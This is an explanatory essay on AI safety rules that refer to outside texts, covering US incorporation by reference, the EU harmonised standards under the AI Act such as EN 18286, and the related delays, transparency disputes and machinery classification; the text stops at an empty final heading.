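# AI safety rules that depend on other texts, and the risk of assuming a standard checklist

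## How a safety rule can refer to another text

Rules on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) come from legislatures, regulators, and company contracts and policies. Some of these rules spell out every duty they impose. Many others rely on a second text, the *referenced text*, to define a duty. The referenced text may be a technical standard, a law for one industry, a regulator's form or a document that the company itself wrote. Someone who reads only the rule will learn that the duty exists but not what it requires.

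The invented rule "Keep the results of every test for five years" is complete on its own, but a second invented rule, "Test the system as standard X, 2024 edition, prescribes", requires the reader to get standard X and confirm that the 2024 edition still applies. A reader who skips that work may fill the gap from memory with a *default checklist*, a fixed list of safety duties (such as a risk assessment, human oversight and a bias test) that the reader assumes apply everywhere, without checking which texts govern the case. Both compliance officers and AI systems asked for advice can make this mistake.

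Drafting by reference is much older than AI, and most of what courts and scholars know about it comes from matters involving cranes, gravel and building codes.

### Five forms of reference

References differ mostly in what happens to someone who does not follow the referenced text.

| Form | Invented wording | Effect of not following the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incorporation | "Lifts must meet standard X, 2024 edition." | A breach of the rule |
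| Presumption of conformity | "A lift that meets standard X is presumed to meet section 4." | The maker has to prove in another way that the lift meets section 4 |
| Safe harbor | "A firm that follows framework Y has a defense." | The firm loses the defense, though it may not be liable |
| "Take into account" | "Firms shall take guideline Z into account." | None, if the firm considered the guideline and can explain its choice |
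| "Comply with applicable law" | "Users must comply with applicable law." | Depends on which laws apply |

US federal regulations use the first form, which they call incorporation by reference. Bremer explains in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (2013) that the law treats the outside material as if the regulation set it out in full. But a legal text can name a standard without incorporating it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites a 2018 ruling in which a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, separated standards that "define one's legal obligations" from those that "serve as mere references". Agencies also name standards in guidance documents, which they can revise more easily than regulations. Bremer advises against this because guidance is not binding, so an agency may struggle to punish a firm for ignoring the standard unless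 the firm has also broken the underlying regulation.

EU product law refers to standards through a *presumption of conformity*. The law states what a product must achieve, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a private standards body to work out how. The result is a *harmonised standard*. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to those requirements, and the presumption applies only to the requirements matched there. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities, who have to show that the product falls short. In reply to a 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission described manufacturers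 who rely on such standards as "automatically deemed compliant", which overstates a presumption that an authority can rebut.

A *safe harbor* protects people and organizations from liability if they follow a named framework. Colorado's AI Act, since repealed, offered a similar defense to firms that followed a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and met some further conditions.

Requiring someone to "take into account" a text is weaker than requiring them to follow it. For example, Circular A-119, from the White House budget office (OMB), governs how federal agencies choose standards. An agency deciding whether a standard is "reasonably available" to the public should consider, among other things, whether the standard's developer lets people read it online for free. The lack of one such factor is not by itself a reason to reject a standard, so an agency can weigh the lack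 of free access, adopt the standard anyway, and still follow the circular.

The rule "Comply with applicable law" doesn't name any text. The reader must first work out which laws apply, and that may be what they hoped to learn from the rule.

A text that a rule refers to often refers to another text. *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a European Court of Justice case, concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked and cost €1.5 million to repair. The supply contract required the crushed rock under the floors to meet an Irish standard. That standard reproduced a European harmonised standard, which referred to another standard for measuring sulphur. The European standards body had adopted this last standard without any request from the Commission. A supplier had to follow the references all the way to it to know whether the rock was acceptable.

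### Where the two traditions come from

The European model dates from May 1985, when the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a resolution that became known as the New Approach. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note on the Dublin dispute, describes how EU directives from then on set only essential requirements, while private bodies of experts and business representatives supplied the technical detail. The standards were supposed to stay optional; under the construction directive in that dispute, they "must remain non-mandatory". The New Legislative Framework of 2008 kept this model and added fuller rules on testing and on the CE mark, by which a maker declares that its product meets EU law.

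Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, describes the EU's AI Act of 2024 as a law of the same kind. A *high-risk AI system* is one that falls under the Act's full safety requirements because of its use or the product it is part of. Such a system reaches the market through voluntary standards, a conformity assessment and a CE mark. The Act does not generally require a licence from a public authority. According to Ahern, the new element is that the old product-safety method now has to protect fundamental rights as well.

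In 1935 the US Congress required agencies to publish their regulations in one place, after a Supreme Court case about an agency that had tried to enforce regulations that did not exist. The resulting code was long, and incorporation by reference began as a way to shorten it. Bremer writes that it took on a larger role in the 1970s, when federal policy started to favor *voluntary consensus standards*, which private organisations write through an open process with balanced participation and a right of appeal. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 made this preference law. Under that act and Circular A-119, agencies must use such standards instead of government-only ones unless doing so would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", and an agency that uses a government-only standard instead must report its reasons.

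When Bremer wrote, the federal code incorporated standards more than 9,500 times. The office that publishes the code estimated, roughly and informally, that printing every incorporated text in full would make the code six or seven times as long.

### Static and dynamic references

A *static reference* points to one dated version of a text, and a *dynamic reference* points to the text as it changes. US agencies that incorporate outside publications must use static references. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), the rules at 1 CFR part 51, requires an agency to give the publication's title, date and edition, and excludes later revisions. To adopt a new edition, the agency must amend the regulation. The Director of the Federal Register must also approve each incorporation. The conditions for approval, set out in eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?*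 (2014), were still in the government's online code in June 2026.

Bremer gives several reasons for the ban on dynamic references. People need to be able to find out what the law is on a given day. The agency also has to judge each edition of a standard for itself, since later editions may not be as sound as the first. Dynamic references also raise a constitutional concern. If a private committee could change a federal rule by revising its own standard, the agency would in effect have given the committee its lawmaking power, and the public would have lost its right to comment before the rule changed.

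This last worry is smaller when the referenced text is a statute. Bremer notes that a federal rule that follows a changing act of Congress delegates nothing to an outsider. The same reasoning supports "comply with applicable law", because whoever amends the law has their own authority to do so. Such a reference almost has to be dynamic, since a contract that froze the law at the date of signature would soon require the parties to follow repealed rules.

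Static references can become outdated. When Bremer wrote, the US workplace safety regulations still referred to crane standards from the 1960s. Equipment on the market tends to follow the newest standard, so an employer with a safer modern crane could be in technical breach of the old one. Agencies deal with this by declining to enforce the old standard or by accepting newer equipment as equivalent. OMB prefers regular review, and commenters supported a cycle of three to five years. One of OMB's reasons is that a company can face conflicting duties when two agencies cite different editions of the same standard. An agency may still keep the old edition if the new one would raise costs by more than its benefits justify.

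The EU's arrangement falls somewhere in between. A product law refers to whatever harmonised standards the Commission has cited, so standards can be added without amending the law. But each citation is to a particular dated standard (the Dublin one was EN 13242:2002), and a committee's new or revised standard has no legal effect until the Commission, a public body, publishes its reference.

### Whether referenced standards are law, and who may read them

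In *James Elliott* the Court held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published a reference to it, even though a private body had drafted the standard and manufacturers could prove conformity by other means. The Court thought it enough that the standard determined whether a product was presumed to conform, and that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the drafting.

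The Court also held that the construction directive harmonised only access to the market, so the standard did not bind an Irish court on how or when the rock had to be tested in a dispute over a sale. A supplier could not assume that the test used for market access would also decide a contract dispute.

If standards are law, people have a strong claim to read them. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled on a request by two transparency groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for access to four harmonised standards. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, interprets the judgment to mean that such standards should be available free of charge because they form part of EU law. The standards bodies that sell them read it more narrowly. CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) accepts an overriding public interest in disclosure but maintains that the ruling did not affect their copyright.

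American courts have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a privately written standard keeps its copyright when a government adopts it as law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the First and Fifth Circuits have leaned towards the view that the standard enters the public domain, while the Second and Ninth Circuits have held that the copyright survives. In 2020 the Supreme Court declared that "no one can own the law", but that case was about works by legislators. Later federal decisions on the point have all held that privately written standards keep their copyright, but most allowed the copying, chiefly as fair use, an exception under which courts permit some unlicensed copying after weighing its purpose and its effect on the market.

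The Third Circuit went the same way in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026). A for-profit website, UpCodes, had posted ten standards that the 2018 International Building Code incorporates. Philadelphia, among other places, has made those standards law by adopting that code. The court refused to order them offline while the lawsuit continues. It thought the fair use defense would likely succeed, but said it still lacked good information on the harm to sales. The publisher had since updated nine of the ten standards, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026). Because the code's references are static, a Philadelphia builder who bought the current editions would have bought nine texts that were not the city's law.

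Congress may yet settle whether incorporated standards keep their copyright. A Senate bill of March 2026 would preserve it as long as anyone can read the standards online for free (IPWatchdog, *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats*, 2026).

### The two errors of a default checklist

What a party must do depends on at least four things, which one can write as a function:

duties = f(product, role, place, date)

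The product matters because standards and sector laws apply to particular kinds of product. Role matters because a rule may bind the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, but not the *deployer*, who uses it at work, or the reverse. Place determines which legal system applies, and date determines which edition. Using a default checklist assumes that the same requirements apply whatever the product, role, place and date.

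Comparing such a list with the duties that f returns can turn up two kinds of error. *Missed duties* apply to the case but are absent from the list. *Surplus duties* are on the list but do not apply. Suppose a firm sells an AI tool that plans warehouse shifts, and works everywhere from one checklist of ten duties:

| Invented case | Duties that apply | Of these, on the checklist | Missed | Surplus |
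|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Country B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Country A, after a referenced standard changes two duties | 12 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If every duty takes 30 hours, the firm spends 300 hours in country A, including 90 on work that no text requires, and still leaves five duties undone. The third row is based on a dynamic reference. With a static reference, the revision would have changed nothing until the legislature adopted it, and a firm that followed the new edition before then would have made the opposite mistake.

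A merged list would cover both countries' duties when it is drawn up, but the firm would do more than either country requires. If the countries have five duties in common, the list contains 15 (12 + 8 − 5), so the firm performs three duties in A and seven in B that the country doesn't require. Merging doesn't work where duties conflict, for instance if A requires the firm to keep staff data for five years and B requires it to delete them after one.

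Missing a duty is usually a worse error than adding one, since it can expose people to harm and the firm to penalties. But surplus duties can be illegal when a government imposes them. In 2014 the European Court of Justice found that Germany had broken EU law by adding its own requirements for construction products that harmonised standards already covered.

### Delegation or one list for everyone

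Despite these errors, there are reasons to leave the detail to outside standards rather than write one list into law for everyone. According to Circular A-119, using outside standards should save the government the cost of writing its own and bring in private expertise. The strongest reason is probably that outside standards can fit a particular sector. The Dublin floors cracked because the rock used was unsuitable, yet a general safety law will never contain a sulphur limit for crushed rock.

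Supporters of delegation also argue that it is faster, but the record is mixed. Committees can revise a standard faster than legislatures can amend a law. Bremer describes a good partnership in the energy sector, where the US regulator's staff take part in the standards body's work and the body revises its standards in response to the regulator's orders. Where references are static, however, a revision has no legal effect until a public body adopts it. The cases of the 1960s cranes and Philadelphia's building code both suggest that adoption is often the slow part.

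Anyone can read a uniform list in one place for free, which helps small firms most. A uniform list also leaves less room for local variation. Ahern worries that if each country guides firms differently in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes (national schemes in which firms test AI systems under a regulator's supervision), the Act could come to mean different things in different places, and firms could shop for the easiest scheme.

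Legislators also answer to voters for a list they wrote, while a standards committee does not. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Commission replied that it monitors the work closely and checks the result against the law, but has no power over technical content that meets the legal requirements. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts came from.

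These objections are strongest against delegating choices of value, such as how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it, and weaker against delegating a method of measuring sulphur. Duties that look much the same for any product, like reporting a serious accident or naming a responsible person, can go in a common list with little loss, but test methods and numerical limits mostly cannot. The New Approach roughly follows this division, putting a short set of essential requirements in the law and the measurements in the standards.

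## Technical standards under the EU AI Act

The New Approach is difficult to apply to the AI Act because there is no agreed way to measure many of the Act's essential requirements. Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk AI systems and cover risk management (Article 9), data governance (10), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), transparency towards deployers (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems.

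Someone has to turn these articles into tests and procedures. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) observe that an engineer who has to "assess robustness" will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily tell whether the other's answer is adequate. The Act mainly relies on harmonised standards to give both a shared text to work from.

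### From the Commission's request to the presumption

The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies. The first version, M/593, dates from 2023, before the Act was adopted, and an amended version, M/613, followed in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, is drafting the standards. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes it as the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries.

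The European Commission follows the drafting but does not write any of the text. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, it said that seven of its officials are observers in JTC 21. They cannot vote, but they attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems that would later prevent a citation. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

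A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone interested can comment through the national standards bodies. The members of CEN and CENELEC then normally vote formally before ratification. Next, the Commission assesses the standard against the Act and its own request, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the existing drafts. They mainly criticised the level of detail, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together.

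If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Providers may prove compliance without following the standards, but some then face a harder assessment. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems, including facial emotion recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a national authority, must assess them. A similar condition applies to some products under other EU safety laws. While the standards are missing, these providers lose a cheaper route to the market.

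Article 41 lets the Commission adopt *common specifications* as a fallback for harmonised standards. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard covering the same requirements, and none expected within a reasonable time. A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes them harder to ignore than a harmonised standard.

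When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write common specifications. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance may help a provider understand the Act, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 covers

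EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the first AI Act standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It took legal effect on 14 October, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal, so a provider that followed the standard in September did not yet have a presumption of conformity.

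EN 18286 mainly concerns one article of the Act, Article 17, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard "changes everything" seems overstated. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the opening pages of the October 2025 draft. The draft's table of contents follows Article 17(1) closely, with clauses on the required strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and clear allocation of responsibilities. The draft applies to providers of any size in any sector. A firm that already has a quality management system, such as a medical device maker that follows ISO 13485, can add the AI requirements to it.

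Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act, reportedly lists only Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1). That sentence requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. If Annex ZA lists nothing else, the presumption of conformity does not cover the required contents of that documentation, which are set out later in Article 11 and in Annex IV of the Act.

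The basis for presuming conformity with Article 17 is slightly unclear. The European Commission's 2025 request refers to a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, but Article 17 is in the next part of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since added a provision that refers to a presumption for both parts.

The other requirements depend on standards that JTC 21 has not finished. After EN 18286 came out, Luxembourg's public quality portal, Portail Qualité, still listed most of these standards as under development. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

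| Article | Subject | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| 10 | Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| 10 | Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| 11 | Technical documentation | EN 18286:2026, reportedly for one sentence | Cited |
| 12 | Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| 13 | Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
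| 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in an earlier plan; prEN 18281 for computer vision | In development |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| 17 | Quality management system | EN 18286:2026 | Cited 14 October 2026 |

The numbering has changed. An older fact sheet from Portail Qualité put logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1 of prEN 18229, and accuracy and robustness in part 2. Part 2 is now about transparency, so a compliance plan that still lists "18229-2: accuracy" cites the wrong document. People have also miscounted the standards, and Smith has seen figures as high as 40, far above the real number.

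Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products.

Until the other standards are available, a provider can follow EN 18286 fully without gaining a presumption that its training data are adequate or that a person can effectively oversee the system. A quality management system can require a firm to test for bias before every release, but it does not determine which test to use or what result is good enough.

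Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should set requirements for products, not for a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources, which it could hardly avoid because Article 17 itself regulates the company. The checklist was made for product standards in general, and the Commission evidently did not treat this item as a bar to citing the standard.

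### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Before EN 18286 existed, the obvious candidate for Article 17 was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Certification bodies already offer certificates for it. The Commission concluded that the standard could not support a presumption of conformity with Article 17, because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from those of the Act.

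ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice often means uncertainty about whether an organisation will reach its own goals. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A firm that thinks mainly about its own goals might see little risk in a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects many older applicants, if few of them are likely to notice or sue. Under the Act, the harm to those applicants counts even if it never costs the firm anything. Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations also assess impacts on people, so the contrast is not absolute, but the Commission considered the difference fundamental.

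*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot show that a particular system meets Articles 9 to 15, because the standard sets out how an organisation should manage AI and contains no technical specification for an individual system. The same is largely true of EN 18286. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, however, EN 18286 is cited in the Official Journal for the article that regulates the organisation rather than the system.

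An annex to the draft of EN 18286 lists which clauses of the standard correspond to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, so a firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its procedures and look for what is missing.

### A trial self-certification

Autischer and colleagues also tried to certify a real system without harmonised standards. They chose RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with the viewer's emotions. They took their criteria from the AI Assessment Catalogue, a long questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six aspects of trustworthy AI. They assessed two of these, reliability and fairness.

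In an earlier attempt they could only record faults, because nobody maintained the installation's original software any more. This time they rebuilt its model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The model classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Original images in the dataset | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Trainable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
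| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its predictions | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original system's documentation reported mainly accuracy, which hid a serious weakness. A model that cannot distinguish between four categories assigns 25% to each, giving an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The rebuilt original was very close to both figures. It often picked the right emotion, but by a tiny margin over the other three. The researchers found this only by testing the model, and conclude that an assessment based on documents alone can miss such problems.

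The original dataset had no information on people's age, gender or race, so nobody could have checked it for fairness. The researchers added these labels with the help of FairFace, an image-labelling tool. The improved model was 3.56 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 points, with accuracy of almost 70% for Caucasian faces and 62% for African-American ones. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers couldn't find more training data for this group and did not fix the problem, partly because older people are not the installation's main audience. They say it would need fixing before certification for other uses.

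The researchers concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because the two accuracy figures come from different datasets. The higher confidence may not be an improvement, because if 78.7% is an average over all predictions, the improved model is about ten points more confident than its accuracy justifies. The researchers also evaluated their own work, using a minimum accuracy of 60% that does not come from any provision of the Act.

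Autischer and colleagues make clear that none of this amounted to compliance. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and filling it in is not the conformity assessment that the Act requires. At present, the provider of a biometric system like this one cannot legally certify itself, because Article 43 requires assessment by a notified body when there are no harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15.

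Where a system is used can determine whether it is legal at all. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. Software that is allowed in a gallery would generally be illegal in a classroom, however well it scored on the catalogue.

### The delay and the new dates

The 2 August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems that the study used no longer applies. JTC 21 had missed its original 2025 target for the standards, and in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before the full working groups received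 them for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the draft would skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would address any enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

Smith reports heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, and thinks they reflect a real conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and other interests, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

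The enquiry preserves the right to comment, but a comment is less useful if it can't change the text before publication. Acting on it could also take a long time, because a correction would have no legal effect until the Commission had assessed and cited the next version.

Legislators postponed the deadline through the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union justified the delay by saying that standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original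 schedule would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

The Commission originally proposed that the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The proposal also set two latest dates, now in the Omnibus, from which the rules would have applied even without standards. The rules could have started earlier if the standards had been ready, but nobody could have looked up the exact starting date in the Act. Fixed dates remove that uncertainty, though the standards could still be late. EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to citation. A draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 and moved at the same pace would gain legal effect around the time the first duties begin, leaving providers almost no time to apply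 it.

Some systems will have much longer to comply. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Different requirements could therefore apply to two identical-looking products on sale in 2029 because one model was launched a few weeks earlier.

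### The complaint about closed drafting

In its complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory called for the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write these standards, make consultants declare their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that people should be able to see how harmonised standards are made because the European Court of Justice has held that they are part of EU law.

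The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's 2024 ruling on public access does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing them could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, to the committee. It said these rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

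On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. This is some evidence against the claim that large companies dominate, but "independent" could include consultants with undisclosed clients, one of the complainant's concerns. A head count is also little guide to who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting. Perhaps better evidence is that an association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The Commission acknowledges that civil society groups still struggle with the length and cost of standards work, despite EU funding.

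The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with this reply. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had left open whether the public interest could also require releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of obtaining more transparency from the standards bodies.

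European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewing the substance of standards before approval, and working to bring in more civil society groups. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under a title that stressed this request, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

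The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission's conduct, but the complaint was largely about private bodies over which the Ombudsman has no direct power. The Commission's legal position is defensible, but it means the public gains a right to read a standard only when it becomes law, after the main choices have been made in private. The public enquiry is the only earlier chance to intervene, so it is more troubling that the October 2025 measures let comments wait for the next version.

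### Whether standards can settle questions of fundamental rights

The Act protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against, and some choices in an AI standard affect how much protection people get. Closed drafting therefore matters more than it would if the standards contained only measurements.

Standards can help with part of this by requiring providers to report accuracy separately for different groups, defining how to calculate the gaps and specifying who should be consulted. The draft of EN 18286 includes explicit requirements on risks to fundamental rights. It also has an annex on consulting affected people, but the annex is informative, which means it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Without common methods, each provider would choose its own, and authorities in different countries could judge the same system differently. Buscemi and colleagues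 warn that such differences could undermine the Act's aim of having one set of rules for the whole EU.

Buscemi and colleagues find no consensus on what level of bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability counts as compliance in a given context, and they expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgment. In the emotion recognition study, for example, the improved model would pass a standard that allowed a gap of ten percentage points between racial groups but fail one that allowed five. Both standards could use the same test, and more precise measurement would not help anyone choose between them. The choice depends on how much unequal treatment is acceptable, for what purpose and to whose disadvantage.

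The acceptable error rate also depends on the setting. The researchers could reasonably tolerate poor results for people over 70 in an art installation, where the worst outcome is an odd turn in a film. The same error rate would be much harder to defend in a system that helps decide who receives medical care. A single limit for all sectors would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

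The Commission's checklist may push JTC 21 towards such limits anyway, since it calls for objectively verifiable tests and no room for arbitrary choices. A number satisfies both demands, even if the committee had no good basis for choosing it. Buscemi and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, in which assessors record how they handled thresholds in each case and later standards draw on those records.

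The Act gives public bodies some control over the resulting standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that protects rights too weakly and, under Article 41, write common specifications in its place. Parliament and the member states can object after citation, and an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity for a particular system. These safeguards are reasonable, but they all require someone to notice that a technical limit contains a decision about rights. Knowing who proposed the limit and why would help, but the minutes that might show this are not public.

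## AI in machinery and aircraft under EU law

The AI Act relies on EU product laws as well as standards. When an AI system is part of a lift, a car or an industrial robot, the EU law for that product helps determine whether the system is high-risk. For some products, the maker will find the resulting duties only in that law.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists these product laws in two groups. Section A has eleven laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, including those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B has nine, on products such as aircraft, motor vehicles, tractors, trains and, since July 2026, machinery.

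An AI system in either group is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, usually by a notified body.

For Section A products, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, alongside the product law. For Section B products, Article 2(2) means that almost none of the Act applies. The exceptions are Article 6(1), a new Article 60a that lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which amend other EU laws and deal with transition and review. Makers can also use the Act's regulatory sandboxes, but only so far as the product law already contains the high-risk requirements. None of these provisions covers how to manage risks or check training data, so the maker of a Section B product can learn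 from the Act that its system is high-risk but has to look elsewhere for what to do about it.

The Omnibus moved only one law, on machinery, from the start of Section A to the end of Section B. The European Parliament had wanted to move every Section A law, but a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) reported no support among the member states for such a "radical change".

Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. If a factory runs an AI system that ranks workers by how well they keep up with a robot, that system is high-risk because of its use. The AI Act's own rules will apply to it from 2 December 2027, regardless of which rules apply to the robot.

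### What counts as a safety component

The European Union changed the definition of *safety component* in the Omnibus because it thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, which now means that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. It also qualifies if it has another purpose but its failure would endanger people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, efficiency or quality control.

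The new definition is almost as broad as the old one, because Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household gas appliances. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient has no safety function, but it is a safety component if its failure could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

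The scope may have narrowed most clearly for property. The definition still covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An efficiency tool whose failure could wreck equipment without hurting anyone might no longer be covered.

The European Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the Omnibus became law. The draft's examples are still useful, but its list of the articles that apply to Section B products is out of date.

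The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines "safety component" differently from the AI Act. Its definition covers only components sold separately, so a robot maker who relied on it would conclude that a built-in camera system is not a safety component. According to the European Commission, only the AI Act's definition counts for Article 6(1) of that Act, and under that definition a built-in system can qualify.

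Even a clear AI safety component is not high-risk if the product does not need third-party assessment. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that decides where to spray chemicals on farmland. Its purpose is to save chemicals, but it could endanger someone standing nearby, so it may be a safety component. But if the Machinery Regulation leaves the sprayer's assessment entirely to its maker, the AI system is not high-risk. For some other machines, such as portable chainsaws for woodworking, the maker can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards. According to the Commission's draft, an AI safety component in these machines is high-risk whichever assessment the maker chooses.

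### One robot from 2027 to 2028

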